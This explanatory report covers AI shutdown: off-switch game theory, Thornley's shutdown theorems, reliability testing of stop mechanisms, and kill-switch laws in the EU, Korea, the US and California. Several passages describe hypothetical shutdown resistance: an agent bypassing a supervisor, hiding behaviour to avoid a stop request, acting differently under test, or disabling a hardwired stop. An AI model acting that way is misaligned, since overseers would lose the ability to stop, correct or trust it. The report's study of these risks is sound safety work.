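*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that an agent can have a reason to accept being stopped if its goal is to do what a person wants and it is unsure what that is. The agent can act at once, switch itself off or let the person decide. In the payoffs set out in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017), switching off is worth zero, and the person knows the value of acting but the agent does not.

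Suppose the warehouse agent is considering a large order. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the company wants the order, which would then be worth 10 points, and a 30% chance that the order is a mistake costing 15. The agent's choices have these expected values:

- Order at once: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5
- Switch off: 0
- Let the supervisor decide: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The agent does best by deferring because the supervisor will approve a good order and block a bad one. It gains 4.5 points by avoiding the possible loss, so it has no reason to disable the off switch.

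This result depends on the supervisor's judgement and the agent's uncertainty. If the supervisor makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, deferring is worth 7 − 11.5*e*, which is better than ordering at once as long as the supervisor is wrong less than 39% of the time. But if the agent is 99% sure that the company wants the order, ordering at once is worth 9.75 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.05*e*, so the agent should defer only to a supervisor who is wrong less than 1.5% of the time. A wrongly confident agent would therefore bypass a supervisor whose judgement is better than its own.

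Later work complicated this conclusion. Wängberg and colleagues treated an irrational person as one who always picks the worse option, which Benavoli and colleagues consider unrealistic. Benavoli and colleagues instead studied people who usually choose well but make mistakes, and found that the AI must still keep track of its uncertainty to remain under supervision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers cases where the person and the AI each have information that the other lacks. Giving either of them more information can make the AI defer more or less often, because it changes which situations they can tell apart. A designer therefore can't assume that a better-informed supervisor will make an AI more willing to defer.

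### Thornley's theorems and Thorstad's objection

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) considers how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proved three theorems that suggest these requirements are hard to meet together.

The first theorem in *The Shutdown Problem* is that an agent will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and will try to cause the press if it prefers what happens when the button is pressed. The second is that an agent that distinguishes between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The theorems assume, among other things, that the agent's preferences are consistent and that it cares about the results of interfering with the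 button but not about the interference itself. An earlier abstract of the paper adds that more patient agents will give up more to influence the button. These agents place more value on distant rewards, so they have more to lose from being shut down now.

Thorstad objects that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A dog may prefer to eat something disgusting but drop it when its owner says so. Similarly, an agent may generally prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once a person asks, because the request is evidence that continuing could do harm. An agent that cares about people's wishes would also prefer not to disobey, which contradicts the assumption that it does not care about interfering with the button. Thorstad therefore argues that the theorems do not show that it would be hard to stop an AI system before it caused a catastrophe. That would also require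 an argument that the agent would disregard an urgent warning.

The objection is persuasive about how a model behaves once someone asks it to stop. The ShutdownMod results fit it fairly well, since most models stopped in most tests, though none of the tasks involved a catastrophe. The objection is less persuasive about behavior before the request, because an agent that prefers to keep running until someone asks it to stop still has a reason to keep that person from asking. It might, for example, hide behavior that would prompt the request.

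Thornley has proposed agents that have no preference between shorter and longer runs. Such an agent would do as well as it could in whatever time it had, without trying to get more. Thorstad describes experiments in which Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins in this way. The agents learned to do so almost perfectly, but an agent that could collect many more coins by extending its run from two moves to five would still choose the shorter run about half the time. Thorstad considers this a large loss to accept unless there is better evidence that shutdown resistance is a serious danger.

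Benavoli and colleagues suggest giving the stop instruction strict priority, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh it. This resembles the instruction that worked for Google DeepMind, but the priority would be built into the agent's preferences instead of its prompt. They acknowledge that an agent would find it hard to learn such a rule from examples of people's choices. Strict priority would make authentication more important, because an agent that always obeyed stop instructions would obey a forged one if it believed it was genuine.

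## How a stop mechanism is tested and made redundant

A stop mechanism that works without the model's cooperation can still break without anyone noticing. Staff find out that the warehouse robot's motors have failed the next time it should move, but its emergency stop may go unused for years, so a welded contactor or worn brake can stay hidden until somebody needs to stop the robot. Engineers look for such faults with periodic proof tests and duplicate important parts so that one fault doesn't disable the whole stop.

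### How often a hidden fault meets an emergency

The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a protection does not work at the moment someone needs it. The simplest case is a single channel, which is one complete path from the trigger to the part that cuts the power. Suppose that dangerous undetected failures occur at a constant rate λ and that a technician tests the channel at intervals of length T. Suppose also that each test reveals every fault and the technician repairs it at once. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Chapter 8. Calculation of PFD using RBD*, part of a Norwegian university course, derive the average probability in these steps:

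1. Just after a test, the chance that the channel is broken is zero.
2. After a time t, the chance is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt as long as λt is small.
3. Just before the next test, it has grown to about λT.
4. An emergency can come at any point in the interval, so the average matters. The average of a straight line from 0 to λT is λT/2.

Their example has a failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one failure in about 57 years. With yearly tests, T is 8,760 hours:

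λT/2 = 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0088

The stop would therefore fail in about one emergency in 114. The channel would pass about 56 tests, on average, before a technician found the first fault, which would typically have been there for six months. If a manager decided after so many passes that the tests were a waste of time and ended them, the probability of failure would average about 8% over the next ten years.

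Even rare faults occur regularly in a large fleet. If 500 robots each have an emergency once a decade, the fleet has 50 emergencies a year. If the stop has a 0.0088 probability of failing in each emergency, it fails about once every two years.

The formula assumes that emergencies are much rarer than tests. In *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*, the UK's Health and Safety Executive gives the rule of thumb that the number of emergencies per year, multiplied by the years between tests, should be far below one. Otherwise an emergency will often reveal the fault before a test does.

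### What a passed test leaves out

Few tests reproduce an emergency. Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Chapter 4. Testing and Maintenance* that nobody would want to test an offshore platform's fire detectors by starting a fire. Testing would destroy some parts, such as the powder canisters that suppress explosions, according to HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*. Technicians therefore use substitute tests, which can miss faults. *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues, 2010) describes a gas detector that technicians test by feeding gas through a special port. The detector passes even if dirt has blocked the main ports that gas would enter through in a real leak.

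Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Chapter 11. Imperfect Proof-Testing*, account for this by splitting the faults into those a test can reveal and those that stay until an overhaul. Suppose that the yearly test can reveal 80% of faults and that the rest persist for the robot's ten-year life:

0.8 × λ × (1 year)/2 + 0.2 × λ × (10 years)/2 ≈ 0.007 + 0.018 ≈ 0.025

The probability of failure is almost three times as high as with perfect tests, and most of it comes from the 20% of faults that the test cannot reveal. Testing every month would reduce the probability only to about 0.018, while a yearly test that revealed 95% of faults would reduce it to about 0.013. It can therefore be worth spending money on a more realistic test rather than on more frequent ones.

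Engineers sometimes test a shutdown valve only partially, because closing it completely may halt a whole plant. They close it by 10% to 20% and check that it moves. HSE gives a hypothetical example of a valve that gets a full test only when the plant shuts down, every four years. Without other tests, its probability of failure is 0.032. Partial tests every three months reduce this to 0.015, but even hourly partial tests could not bring it below 0.014, because only the full test can find the remaining faults.

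Passing a partial test shows that the valve was not stuck at the start of its travel, but not that it can close completely, seal tightly or move against the pressure of an emergency. If separate test equipment moves the valve, the test may also skip the electrical parts that would move it in an emergency. Rausand and Lundteigen point out that some companies add partial tests to improve safety, while others use them to justify fewer full tests and save money. In the second case, the valve may be no more reliable than before, even though it has passed more tests.

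Pressing the emergency stop button on a parked robot is also only a partial test. It can show that the contactors open, but not that the brakes can stop a moving robot.

A test can also cause a fault, because technicians may damage a part or forget to restore it. This happened at Buncefield, where the lever disabled the alarm switch after staff had tested it.

### Two channels with a shared weakness

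Either of the robot's two contactors can stop it, an arrangement engineers call one-of-two. If the contactors fail independently, the chance that both are broken at time t is about (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3 over the interval. With the same failure rate and perfect yearly tests, the average is about 0.0001, or 86 times lower than for one contactor.

Real contactors share a cabinet, a manufacturer and a maintenance crew. A common-cause failure is one event that disables several supposedly independent protections together, such as a current surge that welds both contactors. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Chapter 10. Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, write β for the share of a channel's failures that have a common cause. With β = 10%, the probability of failure is:

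[(1 − β)λT]²/3 + βλT/2 ≈ 0.00008 + 0.00088 ≈ 0.001

Common causes account for about 91% of the stop's failure probability. Because of them, the second contactor makes the stop about nine times as reliable instead of 86 times. A third contactor would reduce the failure probability only from 0.00096 to 0.00088, since this model assumes that a common cause disables every channel.

The result therefore depends mainly on β, which is hard to estimate. A checklist in IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, gives values from 1% to 10% for sensors and for the parts that carry out a stop. Rausand and Lundteigen note that the checklist's scores seem somewhat arbitrary. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) instead examined about 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations. They recommended values from 11% for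 pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers, where an earlier handbook used 5% to 7%. With β = 20%, the two contactors' probability of failure would be about 0.0018, nearly double the previous figure. The number of common-cause failures varied widely between installations, so an average across them may be wrong for a particular warehouse.

Designers can reduce β by removing what the channels share. They can put the contactors in separate cabinets, buy them from different manufacturers or have different technicians maintain them. But if the products differ, technicians have to learn two sets of procedures and may confuse them.

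Redundancy also makes some faults harder to find. A robot with one welded contactor still passes a test of the button, so technicians need to test each contactor separately or check the extra contacts.

Keeping a robot running while its stop channels are being repaired can undo the benefit of having a second channel. In an example from Lundteigen and Rausand, hidden independent faults in a pair of channels contribute 0.000026 to the probability of failure. Disconnecting both channels for a month to repair either one, while the equipment keeps running, adds 0.0015, or 57 times as much. Stopping the equipment during the repair avoids the added risk.

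When every part of a stop chain must work, engineers estimate the chain's probability of failure by adding up those of its parts. If the button has a probability of failure of 0.001, the relay 0.0005 and a single brake 0.0088, the total is about 0.010. Because the brake accounts for most of this total, a second brake could remove most of the risk, while a second button would hardly help.

### Voting on when to stop

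Adding sensors that can each trigger a stop reduces missed stops but increases spurious ones. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Chapter 12. Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, give the example of a fire detector that mistakes reflected sunlight for a flame. They warn that restarting equipment after a false alarm creates its own hazards.

The table assumes that the robot has several laser scanners covering the same area, and that each produces one false stop signal a year. It uses the earlier failure rate, with perfect yearly tests and β = 10% for both kinds of error. It also assumes that staff fix a scanner within hours of a false signal.

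| Rule for stopping | Probability of a missed stop | Spurious stops per year |
|---|---:|---:|
| The only scanner signals | 0.0088 | 1 |
| Either of two signals | 0.0010 | 1.9 |
| Both of two signal | 0.017 | 0.1 |
| At least two of three signal | 0.0011 | 0.1 |

Requiring two scanners to agree nearly eliminates spurious stops, but it almost doubles the chance of a missed stop, because either scanner's failure prevents the stop. The two-of-three rule performs well on both measures, but it needs a third scanner and a part that counts the votes. The table leaves out the chance that this part fails. For a robot that works among people and can restart easily, the one-of-two rule may be good enough. Two-of-three is more attractive where a spurious stop is dangerous.

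### Checks between tests

Automatic checks can find some faults within seconds instead of at the next yearly test. One such check, read-back, compares a command with the resulting state. The contactors' extra contacts allow this check whenever the robot stops.

A test pulse checks an output while the robot is working. The safety controller switches the output off for perhaps a thousandth of a second and checks that the voltage drops. The contactor is too slow to open in that time, so the robot keeps driving. The test detects an output that is stuck on, but not a contactor that would fail to open.

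Cross-comparison checks the outputs of separate channels for differences. If one scanner detects a person and its neighbour detects an empty aisle, at least one of them is wrong. This method can miss a programming error that both scanners share, because their outputs may still agree.

Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues point out that the value of an automatic check also depends on what happens after it finds a fault. The check may stop the robot, or it may only raise an alarm that somebody has to act on.

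The λ in the formulas is the rate of dangerous faults that these checks miss. If dangerous faults occur at a rate of 20 per million hours and the checks catch 90% of them, two per million hours go undetected, as in the example. If the manufacturer wrongly claimed that the checks catch 99%, the stop would look ten times as reliable as it is.

An end-to-end drill triggers the stop as a person would in an emergency and measures the final effect. It can expose faults between parts that work well on their own. A real stop can provide similar evidence if it is recorded in as much detail as a test, but staff still have to test whatever it did not use, such as the red button if the stop was triggered from the dashboard.

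### The kill switch that caused an outage

On 5 December 2025, engineers at Cloudflare, whose network delivers and protects websites, caused an outage by using a kill switch. They were increasing a memory limit in the company's firewall to protect customers from a newly disclosed security flaw, according to Cloudflare (2025). An internal testing tool could not handle the new limit, and customers' traffic did not depend on it, so the engineers turned it off with a switch the company used to disable faulty rules.

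They had used the switch successfully before, and they followed the written procedure. But the tool relied on a rule that ran a second set of rules, and nobody had applied the switch to that type of rule. The software correctly skipped the rule, but later code failed when it tried to read the rule's results, which did not exist.

The command reached the whole network within about a minute, and affected websites began returning error messages. The affected customers accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Automated alerts led staff to declare an incident three minutes after the change, but restoring all traffic took 25 minutes. The error had been in the code for years.

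Earlier uses of the switch were good evidence that it worked on other types of rule. A trial with this type on a few servers would probably have exposed the error without affecting many customers. The company was replacing the software with a newer version in another programming language, and that version did not have the fault. Running both versions limited the damage, just as using different makes of contactor can.

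By spring 2026, Cloudflare had begun releasing most configuration changes gradually and reversing them automatically if problems appeared. This would catch a similar error early, but a kill switch released gradually takes longer to stop something harmful everywhere. A company may need to keep a faster way to release emergency changes and rehearse using it on each type of target.

Cloudflare's staff had relied on the company's own network to reach the tools for repairing it, so a network outage could also cut off those tools. The company built backup access to 18 important services, and more than 200 staff took part in a drill on 7 April 2026.

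### What 300 successful tests show

A stop mechanism can pass every test and still fail later. If it fails with probability *p*, the chance that it works in all of 300 independent tests is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. A tester who sees all 300 tests succeed can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1%.

As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the probability of failure after *n* tests without a failure is 3/*n*. Supporting a claimed probability of 0.001, the figure calculated for the two contactors, would take about 3,000 tests without a failure. A single failure in 300 tests would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

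These limits apply only to the tested conditions. A technician who presses the robot's button 300 times in an afternoon tests the same parts at nearly the same age, and learns little about faults that develop over months without a test. Testing 300 robots once each, after different periods in service, would reveal much more about those faults. Even then, tests on a dry floor would not show how far a loaded robot slides when the floor is wet.

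Another reason to test AI agents repeatedly is that the same agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose running each task several times, rewording the instructions and making the agent's tools fail. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

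Rabanser and colleagues studied ordinary tasks, but their methods would also suit tests of stop commands. A tester could send "stop", "halt" and "don't place any more orders" at different points in a task, then repeat the messages while a tool is not responding. The tester should report the stop rate under the worst conditions as well as the average. Even if an agent stops in 99% of tests, all the failures may come from the one situation in which stopping matters most.

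### Where the formulas stop applying

The failure rate λ describes parts that wear out or break at random. A programming error is there from the day someone writes the code, and more frequent tests help only if one of them triggers it. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues therefore add a separate probability for faults that appear only in a real emergency. IEC 61508 instead applies its calculations mainly to random hardware failures and relies on careful working methods to prevent design errors.

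A stop's estimated failure rate can include or exclude design errors, and there are good arguments for both. Excluding them makes the stop look more reliable than it is. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues report that manufacturers often claim failure rates at least ten times lower than those seen in use, partly because they exclude such errors. But any number for undiscovered programming errors is largely a matter of judgement and can give false confidence, like AECL's unexplained figure of one in 100 billion for the Therac-25.

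The formulas assume that a repaired channel is as good as new, but a software update can introduce a fault that no earlier version had. If the developer updates the robot's harness every week, a yearly test covers only one of about 52 versions. Software should therefore be tested after changes as well as at fixed intervals.

A model, unlike a contactor, may behave differently when it is being tested. In the ShutdownMod experiments, the stop message made real conversations look more like tests. More trials of the same kind would measure the model's behaviour in tests more precisely, but they wouldn't show whether it behaves the same way in use.

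Where people could get hurt, it is safer not to count the model's compliance as an extra channel when calculating the probability that a stop fails. If the model ignores 1% of stop commands and the hardwired stop fails with probability 0.001, multiplying the two gives a one in 100,000 chance that both fail. That calculation is valid only if the failures are independent. A model that can alter the stop mechanism could ignore the command and also disable the hardwired stop, which would make it a common cause of both failures.

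### A test routine for the warehouse robot

Frequent short tests and occasional thorough ones work well together. Suppose that a daily test can reveal 80% of the faults in a single channel and a yearly test reveals the rest. The probability of failure is then about 0.0018, compared with 0.0088 for the yearly test alone. For the robot, a reasonable routine would be:

1. Each day, press the red button while the robot drives slowly along an empty aisle. Measure the stopping distance and check that the dashboard reports an emergency stop.
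2. Release the button and check that the robot stays still until someone deliberately restarts it.
3. Each week, place a test object in front of each scanner and check that the robot stops in time.
4. Each month, open each contactor separately and check that the motors lose power.
5. Each month, click "pause" with the wireless network on and then with it off. Measure how far the robot travels each time.
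6. Each year, in a closed area, test the emergency stop at full speed with the heaviest permitted load, including on the steepest ramp.
7. After any change to the software, the model or its permissions, repeat the tests that the change could affect. Include a stop command sent to the agent halfway through an order, and check the fleet software's records for later actions.
8. After each test, have a second person check that nobody has left a protection bypassed.

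How often to test the stop depends on the robot's failure rates and on how much wear the tests cause. Staff should record the software version, the load and the stopping distance as well as whether the robot passed. If the stopping distance from full speed grows from 38 to 45 centimetres over several tests, the brakes may be wearing out, even though the robot still stops.

Staff should set the pass limits in advance and take the robot out of service after any failed stop. Pressing the button again is a poor check, because a button that fails one time in five will work on the second press 80% of the time.

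## What laws and standards require of shutdown mechanisms

Few AI laws require tests like these, so the warehouse company would mostly be running them by choice. A law on shutdown can require a stop mechanism, testing of that mechanism and accurate reports of its status, and it can specify who may order a stop. The AI laws that mention stopping usually cover only one or two of these four points.

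### A stop button in Europe and a stop order in South Korea

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires a stop mechanism for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 14(4)(e), the people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The supplier must build the stop, and the organization using the system assigns the people who can press it.

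The Act originally required this article to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators postponed it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. As of December 2026, the stop button requirement is therefore law, but suppliers don't have to comply with it yet.

Article 14 does not define a safe state or require periodic tests of the stop button. The supplier must assess its oversight measures in writing before selling the system, but that assessment can't reveal faults that develop later. An introductory passage of the Act says that a system should have built-in constraints that it cannot override. Such constraints would help prevent the system from interfering with the stop button, but introductory passages only guide interpretation of the Act.

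Public authorities can order a supplier to withdraw a dangerous AI system from the market but, as Perez points out, they cannot order anyone to press the stop button. The European Commission can also order the withdrawal of a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot. A provider that disobeys risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In South Korea, by contrast, Article 60 of the 2020 Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency require companies to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people. Companies must comply unless they have good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency could order a shutdown that a company has no means of carrying out. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the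 whole government, with no dedicated body to use it, would work in an emergency. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, mentions this shutdown function only in a provision that funds research into how to implement it.

Perez surveyed forty documents that govern AI, including laws, technical standards and companies' own safety frameworks. Seven contain binding stop requirements: the EU's AI Act, both Korean laws, a Vietnamese law, two sets of Chinese rules and a Californian law on labelling AI-generated content. Only the EU's AI Act, the older Korean law and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a running system. The Californian law, by contrast, makes a developer revoke the licence of a customer who has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

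Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibilities most completely. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can also require a suspension.

Thirteen of the forty are US state laws on companion chatbots, which deal with matters such as referring suicidal users to crisis services. Without them, the proportion rises from seven in forty to seven in 27. Perez left out laws on activities that existed before AI, such as driving, so the survey misses some working powers, including the one California used in 2023 to suspend Cruise's permits for driverless cars.

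### The AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no federal law that requires AI companies to be able to stop their models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to create such a requirement on 23 July 2026. The bill was with a House subcommittee in October, according to Perez, and had not become law by December.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It would cover companies that offer such a system through a hosted service or similar means and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

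A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The department could order any of these steps, but only after deciding that one of the following had occurred:

- Something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut down the system.
- The system did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
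- The system concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

None of the four triggers counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so results like those of Palisade's experiments would not justify an order. The press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face incident and to the government's use of export law against Anthropic's models, but the bill's text does not clearly cover either case. The Hugging Face incident began in a test, and lawyers could argue about whether the test had ended once the agents reached the internet. The order to Anthropic responded to a way around a model's safeguards,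 which is not one of the four triggers.

A company that broke the rules could be fined up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if it disobeyed an emergency order. The higher fine would be severe for a company near the revenue threshold, which earns about $1.4 million a day from its system. A company earning $100 million a day could more easily afford to pay it while fighting the order.

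The bill does not require companies to test their stop mechanisms before an emergency. The department could add tests when writing the detailed rules, but it doesn't have to. Another clause excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a company that tests often and repairs what it finds, but a company that never tests may not discover a defect until somebody orders a shutdown.

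The bill is stricter about what happens after an order. The company must preserve the model's weights and its operating records, tell users how the order may affect them, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The department must then verify this through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data, so a company's "shut down" message would not be the only evidence that the model had stopped.

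A shorter Senate proposal, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would require a kill switch in every advanced model sold in the United States but leave its use to the companies. Kennedy sought unanimous consent to advance it on 16 September 2026, but Rand Paul objected, as reported in Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The objection blocked the bill without a vote on its merits.

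### California's plan for tested shutdowns

California's proposals are more demanding about testing. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order asking officials and outside experts how to strengthen the state's AI laws. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) reports that the topics included a kill switch for the most advanced models and ongoing checks by an independent organization that the switch works. The order itself did not require anyone to install a switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

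Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, which would have required developers of certain large models to be able to shut them down fully. He objected to regulating all large models regardless of the risk they posed, according to *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025).

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes a proposal for verified shutdown procedures at AI companies and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) adds that the state would use this power if a company refused to contain its system, and that developers would have to show that they can shut down their models.

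Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, which argues for the plan, describes the tests in more detail. An independent evaluator would check each company's shutdown plan. The company would also have to look for ways the shutdown could fail, such as the model resisting it or copying its weights elsewhere, or an outsider getting into the controls. A drill that includes these possibilities would reveal much more than a demonstration on a cooperative model.

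An emergency order would require compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. The order would take effect immediately, but the company could ask a court to suspend it.

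These are recommendations, and California had no such power in early December. Legislators could propose bills starting on 7 December. Wiblin notes that a law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, unless two thirds of both houses approved it as an urgent measure or the governor called a special session.

### Kill switches in algorithmic trading

Financial regulators already have rules for a similar problem. Since January 2018, the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unfilled orders at every trading venue they use. Firms must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Compliance staff must have either direct access to the kill function or constant contact with someone who does. Knight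 Capital had no comparable procedure for halting its faulty router.

Each year, the firm must assess its trading systems and controls and write a report for senior management to approve. The assessment must include testing whether the controls, including the kill function, withstand heavy trading. One test uses twice the highest number of messages the firm handled in the previous six months. Testing under load can expose faults that a test in light trading would miss, such as the delays in Knight's monitoring tool. The regulation also requires monitoring systems to raise alerts within five seconds.

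A separate regulation requires trading venues to be able to cancel a firm's orders, for example after a regulator has suspended the firm. This provides a second way to cancel orders, which the firm does not control. Neither method can reverse completed trades, so a firm in Knight's position would still own the shares it had bought by mistake.

A firm can have many controls and still react too slowly, as British regulators found at Citigroup. In May 2022 a trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but created an order for $444 billion. The firm's controls blocked $255 billion of it and passed the rest to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. In 2024 the regulators fined the firm £61.6 million and criticized it for lacking a control that would have rejected the entire order, letting the trader dismiss a warning without reading all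 of it, and acting too slowly on alerts. This case doesn't show how many firms comply, but it is a reason not to rely on self-assessment alone.

The table compares the main provisions.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Must a stop exist? | Must someone test it? | Who checks its status? | Who may order a stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, not yet applicable | Yes, in high-risk systems | No specific test | No specific check | The user organization's overseers |
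| Korea, Article 60 | Law | No, only recommended | No | Nobody | Heads of central agencies |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Yes, at the largest companies | No | The government, after an order | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| California's plan | Recommendation | Yes | Yes | Independent evaluators | State officials, if the company fails to act |
| EU trading rules | Law | Yes | Yes, every year | The firm itself | The firm, and trading venues in some cases |

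### How often people stop harmful AI systems

Perez also studied what happens in practice, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Of 1,400 incidents, Perez kept the 1,213 in which AI was central to the harm. In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, companies, infrastructure providers, courts and government agencies stopped the system 209 times, and technical cut-offs inside the system stopped it 32 times.

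Perez did not count withdrawing a system as a stop if the harm was already complete. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a California shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez recorded no stop.

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have used an existing stop but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible but nobody had put it in place. Perez attributes 506 of these to missing legal authority and 126 to missing technology. But for systems that acted with little supervision, the missing element was most often technology (30 of 35 cases). That supports requiring companies to build stop mechanisms as well as giving officials power to order their use. However, 23 of the 30 cases involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so they are weak evidence about the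 systems that the American bills mainly target.

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently did the initial coding of the incidents. They agreed in 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but they would have agreed in about 63% by chance because so many incidents fell into one category. They agreed in only 60% of cases on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez settled disagreements by rules fixed in advance, and personally resolved the disputed cases involving agents or physical harm. Perez also rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and corrected five.

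The split between legal and technical gaps is less certain than the 80% figure. Perez has no measure of agreement for the split, which depends on classifying deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. Someone who thinks the main obstacle is detecting such content would call many of these gaps technical.

The 80% also doesn't measure how often stop mechanisms fail, because a shutdown that prevents harm is less likely to be recorded in the database, and many of the recorded harms, such as a defamatory answer, are over before anyone could intervene. The study is stronger evidence that institutions carry out most recorded stops than that kill switches seldom work.

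### The argument over mandatory kill switches

Supporters of a mandate argue that companies should not decide alone whether to build a shutdown mechanism, because other people bear much of the harm if one is missing. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI stopped its tests. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported guaranteed shutdown capability, but people may answer differently when they learn which services a shutdown would interrupt.

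A law could also give governments a clearer procedure than the one used against Anthropic in June. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a fair and transparent legal process.

Paul objected to Kennedy's bill because a broad mandate could reach search engines and software that helps doctors prescribe drugs. The Kill Switch Act's thresholds for revenue and computing power partly address this objection. A small medical company would be exempt, but its product might stop working if it relied on a large company's model that was shut down.

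Such collateral damage can outlast the stop. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, drilling permits fell sharply and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A court blocked the order because the order treated every rig as equally dangerous, but the government withdrew it and issued another with the same effect.

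The bill's drafters anticipated some of this damage. The department would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure. It would also have to consider slowing the service, restricting particular capabilities, and switching to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. These measures help only if customers have prepared for them. A hospital that has never tested its backup may find during the emergency that it doesn't work.

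Critics also worry that an attacker who took over the control that shuts down a widely used model could disable thousands of businesses at once. AI companies already have such controls, as Anthropic's withdrawal of two models showed, so some of this danger exists without a mandate. The Kill Switch Act would have officials send orders to the company rather than operate their own switch, which avoids adding another remote connection. The company would still need a reliable way to recognize forged orders. Requiring two employees to approve a shutdown would make an attack harder but slow a genuine stop.

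A government could misuse the power to order a shutdown against a company it disliked. Kennedy would leave the switch with the companies, but that does not help when a company refuses to use it. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, and the department would have five days to reply. The order would stay in force during that time, so a mistaken shutdown could last a week before the first review ended. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. California offers more protection by requiring compelling evidence and the least restrictive measure, though courts would have to interpret both requirements quickly.

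The federal bill also doesn't specify when an order must end. Aviation offers a better model. The US regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, before investigators had established the cause of the crashes, and lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying the repairs each aircraft needed before it could fly. An AI law could let the regulator order a quick stop on preliminary evidence and then require it to set out what the company must fix.

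Developers cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, even if a law requires it. SB 1047 therefore limited the shutdown duty to models and copies under the developer's control. The Kill Switch Act focuses on companies that provide access to a model, which could include a large cloud company running a downloaded model for its customers. It would not cover someone running a copy on private computers. Supporters can reasonably reply that being able to stop the largest services is still worthwhile, since many agents depend on them.

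Perez goes further, proposing emergency powers to make the companies that supply computing and network infrastructure shut AI systems down. Such an order could stop a downloaded model running on rented computers even if its developer could not. But these companies may not know what their customers are running, and a hurried order could cut off other customers on the same machines.
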